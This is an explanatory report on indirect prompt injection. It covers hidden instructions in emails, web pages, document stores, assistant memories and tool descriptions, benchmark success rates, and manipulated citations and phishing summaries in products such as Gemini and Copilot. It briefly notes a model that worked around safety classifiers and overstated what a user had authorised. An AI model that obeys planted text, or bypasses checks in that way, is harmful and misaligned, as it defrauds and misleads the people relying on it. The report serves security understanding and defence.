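# Attacks that use AI outputs to mislead the people and systems that act on them

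## How a model's output becomes a means of attack

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, a summary, a score or code. People act on this output, and increasingly other programs do too. An attacker who can influence the output can therefore deceive its recipients without contacting them. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes this as a shift in attackers' goals. Attackers conventionally tried to gain higher access rights on a machine or to move between machines on a network. When a system includes an AI model, they can get the effect they want by manipulating the model's output.

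Suppose an accounts clerk has an invoice to pay and asks the company's AI assistant for the supplier's bank details. The assistant searches the company's email, finds a message that appears to come from the supplier, and replies with the account number in it. A fraudster planted that message a week earlier, and the account belongs to the fraudster. The assistant has given the clerk the right bank details dozens of times before, so the clerk trusts the number and sends the payment.

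This fraud has four steps. The attacker influences the model (by sending an email), the model produces a false or harmful output (the account number), someone or something trusts that output (the clerk), and an action follows (the payment). If any step fails, the fraud fails, as it would have if the clerk had telephoned the supplier to check the number. The trusting party could also be an automated pipeline, a chain of programs in which one program's output triggers the next without a person deciding. For example, the company could let its payment software take the account number directly from the assistant. The clerk and the payment software are both "downstream" of the model, meaning that they receive its output and act on it.

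Fraudsters sent false bank details by email long before there were AI assistants. The assistant mainly changes where the details appear to come from. If the clerk had opened the email, they might have noticed an odd sender address or an unexplained change of bank, but they saw only a number from the company's own assistant.

### Models, retrieval and agents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it predicts a likely next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. When it answers a question, it can draw only on what it learned in training and the text in its current input, which engineers call the context window.

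A model's training data does not include last week's email, so many applications add retrieval. The application searches a collection of documents (the web, a mailbox, a company's files) and pastes the passages it finds into the context window next to the user's question. The clerk's assistant got an account number this way. Anyone who can add text to the collection therefore has a chance of getting it into the context window.

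An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email, a browser or a code shell, to carry out a task. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop in which the model plans, calls a tool, takes in the result, updates its memory, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Each time through the loop, the model can take in text that somebody else wrote.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this. The attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or web page, so that the model follows them. The fraudster's email might include an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to prefer its bank details to any others. Or the fraudster might state the false details without any instruction and hope that the assistant repeats them. Either way, the company now has a hijacked model, which is one whose output an attacker currently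 influences although its owner still trusts it.

The term "indirect prompt injection" dates from early 2023. Until then, researchers had assumed that the person attacking a model was also the person typing to it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied cases where they were different people. They built test applications on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, and they also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, by hiding instructions in web pages that its browser sidebar read. The hijacked assistant then tried to manipulate its user. In one session, it told the user they had won a gift card and urged them to follow a link quickly. In another, with a researcher playing a journalist, it moved from the weather to personal questions, and once it had the user's name, it used the name while pressing them to click. The hidden instructions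 set the goal, but the model chose how to persuade the user.

Greshake and colleagues also got Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly. They listed automated pipelines, such as spam filters and email programs that read and send messages with little oversight, among the possible targets. Their evidence came from sample sessions in which researchers acted as the victims and the Bing Chat test pages were stored locally. The models they tested have long been superseded. The paper now matters as history because it described hijacked assistants that manipulate their users before such assistants were common.

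### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Older software had a similar-looking problem and largely solved it. A carelessly written website may insert a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can get the database to run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language that databases use. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database engine never treats the text as a command.

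David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why the defence against SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Suppose a recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then supplies a CV in which the candidate has hidden a request for approval. The model receives the instruction and the request as tokens in one sequence and processes both in the same way, to predict the next token. There is no separate channel for data because the model has no internal distinction between data and instructions.

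Developers wrap each stretch of text in labels that identify it as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to take information from tool text without obeying it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from that activity. Because only the labels differed, the probe could learn only to detect the labels. They then took messages that real users had written to chatbots and relabelled them as tool output. In all four models, the user-like writing outweighed the new label, and the probe still put the average probability that the text came from a user at 76 to 88 percent.

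The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an agent upload a secret file while it summarised a web page, using the same command each time but varying the text around it. The success rate rose from 2 percent when the probe scored the command as least user-like to 70 percent when the score was most user-like. Sometimes a plain statement that the following text came from the user was enough to raise the score. The four models were of moderate size, but it is reasonable to infer that the result applies to the largest commercial systems, since they use the same kind of labels.

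*ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the missing boundary between instructions and data by changing the numerical form in which data enters the model, so that the same word is represented differently depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document. Models with this change separated the two better, even without special safety training, but they don't guarantee separation the way a parameterised query does. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise calls labels, delimiters and written warnings useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

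How often injections succeed depends on the setting and on how many times the attacker can try. According to figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 and VentureBeat reported, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment all failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, describes the company's most robust model up to then on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. It also reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. An email saying that head office has approved a change of bank account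 would contain such a claim.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small test from November 2026 that illustrates partial separation. Howard gave two current assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. The printed page showed five numbered problems and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical but held extra text that only software could extract, including a sixth problem and some odder requests, one of them for a cryptographic signature. Both assistants ignored the signature request, and Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes as content rather than instructions. But both solved the sixth problem, and neither had added one when working from the clean version. Howard ran each condition only once per assistant, so the test can't show how often this happens. It does show that a document can change what a model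 takes its task to be even when the model doesn't follow the document's more suspicious requests.

In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI compares prompt injection to the scams that people face online and doubts that anyone will ever solve it completely.

### Social engineering when the target is a program

In security, social engineering means attacks that deceive people. One definition in the *social engineering* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, is gaining someone's confidence and then deceiving them to obtain sensitive information, unauthorized access or money. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* lists trust, authority, fear and social compliance as the features of human psychology that these attacks exploit.

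OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI, in which a third party misleads the model. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), also from OpenAI, adds that the most effective real attacks now read less like commands and more like plausible office correspondence. Its example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, was an email about a company restructuring that assured the assistant it had full authorization to process employee records. The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI argues that filters do badly against such messages because detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

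The Decoder, a technology news site, called the comparison with human scams misleading, and the comparison does have limits, since payment software can't be frightened or want to please a superior. But a program, like a person, can act on a false claim because of where the claim came from. The payment software would do nothing with an account number in a stranger's email. It acts on the same number when it comes from the assistant, because its developers decided in advance to trust the assistant's answers. People can also trust automated systems too readily, and psychologists call the tendency to accept their output with too little checking automation bias.

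A clerk may wonder why a local supplier has opened an account abroad, but software will question the change only if somebody programmed it to check. Without that check, it will repeat the mistake on every invoice. Software can also fail because of an output's format, whether or not its content is true. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) gives the example of a program that expects comma-separated values. An attacker who gets the model to insert one extra comma can corrupt whatever reads the file next. Security engineers call the underlying fault improper output handling, which means passing model output to another component without checking or encoding it for that component.

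### The confused deputy

In computer security, a trusted program that someone with less authority misuses is called a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

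No component had malfunctioned. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's request, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file. The remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities", tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. A user without a token for the billing file could no longer get the compiler to write to it.

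The clerk's assistant is in the compiler's position. The fraudster can only send email to the company, but the assistant can give the company's staff answers that they act on. David C accepts the comparison but argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", because Hardy's remedy relies on keeping the two sources of authority apart and the model does not keep them apart. Designers can therefore only limit the damage, and nccdavid argues that they should plan as if the model itself were a potential attacker, giving it no access that they would refuse an attacker and validating all its output.

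In one respect, the clerk's case is harder than Hardy's, because the fraudster borrows the assistant's credibility, which access-control lists don't cover. The Tymshare user borrowed a permission, which an operating system records and can be made to restrict more tightly.

### AI-written phishing, model errors and unprompted deception

A wrong account number can reach the clerk in other ways that involve AI. The most familiar is phishing, which NIST defines in one entry as a digital form of social engineering that uses authentic-looking but bogus emails. A criminal may well use a language model to write the email, but the clerk who falls for it is relying on an email, and the model is only a writing tool.

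Li and colleagues use the term agent-mediated deception for an attack that compromises an agent in order to deceive the person who relies on it. They stress that the attack takes two steps, since the attacker has to mislead the agent first. They contrast its victims, who ask whether the agent has finished the task, with people looking at an unexpected email, who ask whether it is safe.

The assistant might also get the number wrong without an attacker, perhaps by mixing up two suppliers. Greshake and colleagues noted that early search chatbots made factual mistakes, and even cited one another's, without any adversarial prompting. Current models still make errors. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. An accidental error isn't made for anyone's benefit, and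 a payment to a garbled account number will often be rejected, whereas an attacker chooses a number that works. The distinction is unclear only when a model's mistakes are regular enough for someone to predict them and prepare to exploit them.

Finally, a model may mislead its user without an outsider supplying the falsehood. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The clerk, seeing a wrong number on a screen, could not tell whether it came from the model itself, a planted email, or a simple mistake. But the clerk's company would have to look for the cause in the model's training in the first case and in its own mailbox in the second.

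## How attackers gain influence over what a model says

The fraudster in the clerk's case needed only the company's email address. Other attackers publish web pages, edit shared documents, plant notes in an assistant's memory or write the descriptions of tools that an agent uses. All of these methods put the attacker's words into the model's context window, but they differ in how many people one attempt can reach and how long it keeps working. Security companies published a lot of field evidence in 2026, but most of it records attempts, because a company that scans email or web pages sees what attackers have written but rarely sees how other people's assistants responded.

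### Hidden text in emails

An AI assistant that summarises an inbox reads email from anyone, including attackers. In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda described phishing emails that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation. The email included a password-protected attachment and its password, and opening the attachment would lead to malware or stolen credentials. A hidden instruction in the email could make the assistant summarise it as legitimate or urgent, so an employee who had ignored the email might open it because of the summary.

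Another of Barracuda's examples is close to the clerk's case. The sender hid an instruction in an invoice email to add a false priority action, changing a vendor's payment details, to the summary.

The senders hid their text by putting it in comments in the email's HTML code, styling it to be invisible, encoding it, or using "zero-width" characters, which take up no space on a screen. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, points out that the text reaches the model only if the email tool extracts it and passes it on. A tool that forwards only what a person would see keeps the hidden instruction from the model. If the tool also forwards hidden text, the instruction can take effect each time the assistant reads the email, until someone deletes the email.

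Barracuda did not say how common these emails are, and neither account of its research describes an assistant obeying one. The company has a count for an older trick, "text salting", in which senders hide large amounts of harmless text in an email to mislead filters, including AI-based ones. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026) puts that count at more than 1 million. Criminals therefore already hide text from people on a large scale to influence software. Nobody has published a figure for how many now add instructions for assistants.

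### Hidden text in web pages

To reach an agent on the web, an attacker needs their own page or a way to add content to someone else's. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists site owners, contributors and adversaries as people who can embed instructions in a page. According to Anthropic, a browser agent also reads advertisements, embedded documents and scripts that load with the page, so even the site's owner may not know everything the agent will read. The influence normally ends with the task, because the next task starts with a fresh context window, but the same page can influence every agent that visits it.

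Google searched the public web for known patterns of injected instructions. The search covered a repository of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's main finding, which was that most of the injections seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site authors, without the advanced techniques in recent research. A few site authors had planted commands to delete all the files on a visitor's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Injections that Google classed as malicious increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. That increase is hard to interpret without a starting number, and a search for known patterns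 will miss new ones. Still, the results suggest that serious criminals had planted few of the injections on the open web in early 2026.

Clearer criminal cases had appeared by July 2026. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python software library. Its makers filled it with search keywords so that an agent looking for help with the library would find it. They placed instructions outside the visible part of the page and repeated them in the structured data that describes the site to search engines. The instructions presented a $3 licence as the fix for an error message and offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. Buyers who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the scam did not depend on agents. Zscaler found ten linked repositories on the code-sharing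 site GitHub that led to similar pages.

Zscaler then built an agent with browsing and payment tools, set no spending limit, and ran it against the site in a sandbox, using 26 models in turn. The agent paid when running on four of them: two Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler calls the results evidence of "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong because the victims were test agents, even though the site was real. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the site requested, and Zscaler thinks the money may have come from earlier scams. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, since $1 to $5 would fall within the spending limits people typically give agents.

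### Pages written for AI search

AI search services retrieve pages from the public web and answer with links. Like the fraudster's email, a retrieved page may need only a plausible false statement to mislead, with no hidden instruction. Marketers call the legitimate practice of writing for these services generative engine optimisation.

The second campaign in Zscaler's report used both methods. The attackers copied DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar web address and hid text claiming that their copy was the authoritative site. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which addresses to trust. None accepted the fake site when the material they were given included the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given other web sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. The attack's success therefore depended less on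 the hidden text than on whether the model had genuine material to compare with the fake page.

In June 2026, Netcraft, a company that tracks phishing sites, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity ordinary questions about how to log in to the websites of large banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that the 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. Malicious links appeared in 1.7 percent of the answers, or about 50, and made up 0.28 percent of all links. Perplexity returned the most malicious links. In one Copilot chat, the first link led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. Even a low rate can matter here because people ask these questions just before they type in a password.

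These results go further than most field evidence, because the attackers' pages reached the answers of widely used products. Netcraft does not report that anyone lost money or establish that the phishers wrote their pages with AI search in mind, and some of the pages were basic phishing sites. In Netcraft's 2025 research, brands did not control 34 percent of the sites that assistants gave for them, but many of those addresses were unclaimed domains that a model had made up, and an attacker would have had to register them first. In 2026, the services were retrieving pages that attackers already ran. TechRadar describes a Microsoft report that also found that attackers had got AI tools to recommend malicious sites.

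Other sources give better evidence that writing for AI search works. Netcraft recounts that in February 2026 a technology journalist published one page on his own website claiming to be the best in his profession at eating hot dogs, and several major search services repeated the claim. Presumably no other page disputed it. Netcraft also cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78 percent of traditional search-spam attacks. But text built for AI retrieval, such as text packed with reworded versions of the expected question, doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers.

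The attacker here doesn't need access to the victim's systems or even to know who the victim is. One page can mislead everyone who asks a relevant question, for as long as the page stays online and the search service keeps retrieving it. Pages are also cheap to make. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, from 2025, counted more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages aimed at cryptocurrency users, many of them styled as product documentation. The main obstacles are the services' spam filters and competition from genuine pages. That competition should be strong when someone asks for a bank's login page, but there may be no good page that answers an obscure question.

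### Poisoned document stores

Many companies connect a model to a private collection of documents, such as policies, support articles and supplier records. To poison the collection, an attacker has to get a document into it, perhaps through a stolen staff account, a wiki that contractors can edit, a support ticket that software adds automatically, or a public page that the company copies.

Retrieval software typically splits documents into passages and picks the few that best match a question. A planted passage therefore has to resemble the expected question as well as contain the false answer. If the clerk's company kept supplier details in a shared store, a false page about the supplier's bank account could deceive every clerk who asked, not just the one whose mailbox held the fraudster's email. The page could also last much longer than the email, because few people read a whole document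 store and deleting the original may leave a copy in the search index. Planting it is harder, though, because an outsider who can email a company usually cannot write to its supplier records.

There is little field evidence for this route. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025) listed the poisoning of retrieval systems among evolving threats. Zscaler warns that when an agent mistakes a malicious site for a genuine one, the site's content may end up in a document store, which would turn a brief web attack into a lasting one. Neither source describes an actual case.

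Attackers can plant instructions in code repositories, which many people contribute to and coding agents read. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 40 tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, on isolated test machines. They planted instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and the output of commands. In one example, a comment in a program directed the agent to upload a private access key. Across 19 models, the planted instructions influenced the agent's actions or decisions in an average of 19.6 percent of attacked runs, as judged by another language model. Automatic checks on the machines and the agents' actions gave a lower average of 15.4 percent. No model explicitly refused in more than 1 percent of runs, so agents that avoided the planted instructions generally did so without declining anything, and a repository's owner might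 never learn that the instructions were there.

### Planted memories

Many assistants save facts about a user and add them to the context window in later conversations. An attacker who gets a sentence saved this way can influence those conversations.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses were promoting themselves by trying to plant instructions in AI assistants' memory. They put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages, which opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor only had to click once. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including finance, health and legal services. None of the companies were scammers, and one sold security products.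 Free software for making the buttons was marketed as a way to build a website's "presence in AI memory".

Pre-filled prompts also bypass the labels that distinguish a user's words from a web page's. The prompt arrives as the user's own message, so even a model that follows the labels perfectly would have reason to obey it.

Microsoft's numbers count attempts, and the company says that their effect varied between assistants and over time. It also says it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported earlier. It used a fictional website to show a planted entry among an assistant's saved memories, but it gives no figure for how many real users have one. In its most serious example, which is hypothetical, a finance chief commits millions to a supplier that the assistant was primed to recommend. Microsoft also warns that many of the promoted sites have comment sections,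 so an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust what strangers write there.

A planted memory lasts until someone removes it, and a model that spots one may still leave it in place. *Bad Memory*, a 2026 study of agents that keep their memory in files, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a planted rule favouring a brand and refused to act on it, but left the deletion to the user, so the rule was still there in later sessions. GPT-5.2 moved a planted instruction from one file to another without identifying it as malicious. If the user then switches to a weaker model that reads the same files, that model may follow the planted instruction.

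### Altered tool descriptions

An agent's developers give the model a list of available tools, with each tool's name, a description of its purpose and the information it needs. The model uses the descriptions to decide which tool to call. Outside companies and volunteers write many of the tools.

Someone who publishes a tool, or takes over an existing one, can put instructions in its description. The clerk's company might install a currency converter whose description includes a line about where to look up suppliers' bank details. The model reads that line whenever the tool is on its list, even if nobody converts any currency. The influence lasts as long as the tool stays installed, and if the software fetches the description again, the publisher can change it after the company has approved the tool. The main limit is that someone at the company has to install the tool.

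None of the campaigns above used this route. *IterInject* (2026) cites research on it from the same year, covering malicious tools and the "skills" that people share for coding assistants, but there is no count of real attacks comparable to Netcraft's or Microsoft's.

### How often agents follow planted instructions

Field reports can show that attackers are trying, but calculating a success rate requires a known number of attempts. Korgul, Yang and colleagues measured a success rate in December 2025 in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They used working copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork, and wrote three everyday tasks for each site, such as looking up an event or checking a job candidate's profile. They then placed persuasive text, with a button or link, in a field that an ordinary user could edit, such as an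 event's location.

The text combined one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority or scarcity, with one of five techniques for manipulating language models. That made 35 versions for each of the 18 tasks, or 630 runs per model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the button or link, which led to a site outside the task. The researchers chose this measure because an attacker controls everything the agent reads after the click. Measuring clicks also avoids a common ambiguity in longer malicious tasks, where an agent that fails partway may have either refused or been incompetent.

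The agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25 percent. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 13 percent, followed by Llama 4 Maverick at 17, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 20, GPT-OSS-120B at 27, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 30 and DeepSeek-R1 at 43. Llama's rate makes it look more resistant than it is, because it completed only 22 percent of the tasks even without an attack, compared with 89 percent for GPT-5. In another 639 runs, the agent encountered the planted text and then used up its 35 steps without finishing, so an attack could disrupt a task without redirecting the agent.

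Small changes to an attack greatly affected how often it succeeded. On one Gmail task, three models clicked buttons 46 to 66 percent of the time but clicked links with matching text only 6 to 9 percent of the time. For two other tasks, Korgul and colleagues reworded up to a fifth of the attack text to refer to the task, for instance by replacing "content" with "event details". Successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 runs on the calendar site and from 14 to 35 on the food-delivery site. The text's position also mattered. When the task was to find out where a candidate could work, text in the candidate's "About" section succeeded about half the time, while text in an unrelated post hardly ever did. An attacker who can guess what an agent has to read therefore has a much better chance of success.

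The counts also show that blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions succeeded in about 15 percent of runs, while fake reasoning steps, written as if the agent were already working through the problem, succeeded in about 30 percent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, a public competition in which fake reasoning came first among 27 strategies by a small margin. Both results fit the finding of Ye and colleagues that models infer who is speaking partly from how the text sounds.

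In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested newer models and included a group of tasks drawn from legal work, in which attackers tried to redirect confidential emails or insert damaging admissions into court filings. The results of the four tests look contradictory because their percentages count different things.

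| Test | Setting | What the percentage counts | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korgul and colleagues | Copies of six websites | Runs in which the agent clicked | 13% (GPT-5) | 43% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Tool use, coding and computer use | All attempts, including competitors' failed drafts | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| *DTap* | Legal work | Attacks that achieved their goal | 9.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 66.2% (GPT-5.2) |
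| Nguyen and colleagues | Command-line work | Attacked runs that the model judge marked as compromised | 3.2% | 41.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5 percent, for example, is a rate per attempt. Over about 12,000 attempts, competitors still found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Unlike real attackers, they could also see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

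Newer models usually resist attacks better than their predecessors, but the improvement is uneven. When the competition's organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. In *DTap*'s legal tasks, about 58 percent of attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.4, slightly fewer than against GPT-5.2, and 56 percent succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks that work on a strong model also tend to work on weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models.

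Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 has the best published results. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.8.

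## How manipulated answers are made to look trustworthy

After an attacker's text reaches a model, the attack still depends on someone believing the answer. An assistant's answers already have some credibility because they are fluent on any topic and appear in a familiar window. Attackers can add to that credibility by influencing particular parts of the answer.

### The parts of an answer that carry trust

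*LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US non-profit MITRE, lists five parts of an answer that attackers can manipulate to make it look trustworthy: language, links, citations, the details of retrieved documents, and recommended follow-up actions. The product's name and interface also lead people to trust the answer, although the attacker doesn't create them.

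People often recognise a fraudulent email by its clumsy grammar or a greeting that a colleague would never use. An AI assistant usually restates what it has read in its own even, competent style, which removes these clues and makes the answer seem well informed. An attacker can also instruct the assistant to use a particular tone. False security warnings sound urgent so that the reader acts before checking, while instructions for installing malware tend to sound reassuring.

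A link suggests that the assistant found the page and judged it relevant and safe. The reader may see only the link's label, which the attacker can choose, and not its address. A citation suggests that a document exists, that it supports the sentence next to it, and that anyone could check. Because checking seems possible, a reader in a hurry may trust the citation without doing it.

Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* explains that references in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, keep the sensitivity label of the original file. The label is meant to stop confidential data from leaking, but a clerk who sees "Confidential" beside an account number could reasonably infer that the number came from the company's own records.

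A suggested next step, such as a number to call or a button to press, makes the assistant seem to have understood the reader's problem. It also saves the reader from working out what to do, which is when a clerk, for example, might have decided to telephone the supplier.

An AI assistant's interface leads readers to infer that the software's maker, or the employer who installed it, vouches for whatever appears there. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security company Permiso, calls this "trust transfer". It argues that people have learned to distrust emails but have not been taught to distrust the panel that summarises them. Permiso did not test this explanation on readers.

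### Three ways to misuse a citation

An attacker can get a model to cite a real document that doesn't support the claim, cite a document that doesn't exist, or accurately cite a document that the attacker wrote. MITRE's *Citations* separates these three variants, which differ in how easily a reader can catch them.

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, showed how the wrong source can appear in Copilot. Its researchers read the traffic between Copilot's servers and the program on the user's screen, and found that Copilot marks each reference with a number. The program turns that number into a link to the matching item in a list of retrieved sources. When the researchers asked for particular numbers, Copilot displayed references it would otherwise have left out. An attacker who controls the numbers can therefore put a genuine file's name beside a sentence that came from somewhere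 else, although a user who opened the file would discover the mismatch.

Inventing a source was harder in Copilot, because Zenity Labs could display only references already in the context window. A model that writes its own web addresses has no such limit. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "phantom squatting", in which attackers register made-up domains like those in Netcraft's 2025 research. A reader who clicks the invented link will then find a working page. Security filters also have little evidence against the page, because a newly registered domain has no history and is on no blocklist.

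Checking the citation won't help when the attacker wrote the cited document. Analysts at ZeroFox, another security company, searched for a travel brand's contact number, and one of the top results was a PDF on a University of Michigan shared drive that contained a false number. If an assistant cited this file, a reader who clicked the link would see a university's web address and the same number the assistant had given. To catch the deception, the reader would have to ask who put the file there.

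### False security warnings in summaries

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes an attack on the email summaries that Google's Gemini assistant writes for Workspace customers. The attack was a laboratory demonstration that a researcher had submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that pays for reports of security flaws. The attacker controlled only the contents of one email. The email contained harmless visible text followed by an instruction in white, zero-size type, inside a tag implying that an administrator had written it.

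When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini ended its summary with a false warning that their Gmail password had been compromised and that they should call a support number and quote a reference code. The email had no link or attachment for a filter to inspect. Google runs Gmail, so a warning about a stolen Gmail password was plausible coming from a Google product. Anyone who called would reach the attacker by phone, where email security software can't intervene.

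In the demonstration, Gemini repeated the attacker's warning word for word. No real victim was involved, and Figueroa gives no success rate. He rates the social impact as moderate, because an attacker can send such emails in bulk but each recipient still has to ask for a summary. Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and the technique still worked after Google published mitigations. Google responded that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of the attack in real use, according to TechBriefly (2025).

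Permiso repeated the idea against Microsoft Copilot in January 2026, also in its own tests, and found that the result depended on where the user asked for the summary. Outlook's "Summarize" button refused when the email contained an obvious instruction, but became less predictable when the researchers added more ordinary business text around it. The Copilot chat pane in Outlook was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams was the most compliant, and produced a normal summary followed by the attacker's text. Because all three carry the same product name, a user has no reason to expect these differences and may try another if one refuses to summarise an email.

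The false alert in Permiso's demonstration reported a sign-in from an unrecognised device and offered a link for securing the account. In some tests, Copilot also searched the user's recent Teams messages and put material from them into the attacker's link, so a click could send it to the attacker. Permiso calls this a realistic but not guaranteed path to data theft, because it depends on the user's permissions and the company's other controls. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days of the report, finished its fixes on 11 March 2026 and gave the flaw the public identifier CVE-2026-26133.

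OpenAI was slower to respond to a related report. In May 2026, Permiso disclosed "ChatGPhish", a laboratory attack that placed instructions on a web page. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarise the page, the summary could contain phishing links, false account alerts, remote images and QR codes (The Hacker News, 2026). QR codes help attackers because victims will probably scan them with a phone, which may lack the protections on a work computer. According to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures*, OpenAI answered the first submission with "Not Reproducible" and had apparently not fixed the problem by the time of disclosure, after a second submission and a follow-up question.

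### A false bank account beside a genuine reference

The closest documented match to the clerk's case is a laboratory demonstration that Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. According to Fortune (2024), his attacks on Copilot all used the product as Microsoft intended, by asking it questions about the user's own workplace data.

The attacker controlled one email, needed no account at the company, and did not need the victim to open the message. They did have to guess roughly what the victim would ask, so that Copilot would retrieve the email. According to MITRE's case study of the exercise, which PromptRiskDB's *Citations* reproduces, the email had two parts. The first was a passage written to match a question about a supplier's banking information, with the attacker's bank account in place of the real one. The second told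 Copilot to treat this passage as a retrieved document, ignore all other sources and print a reference in Copilot's own format.

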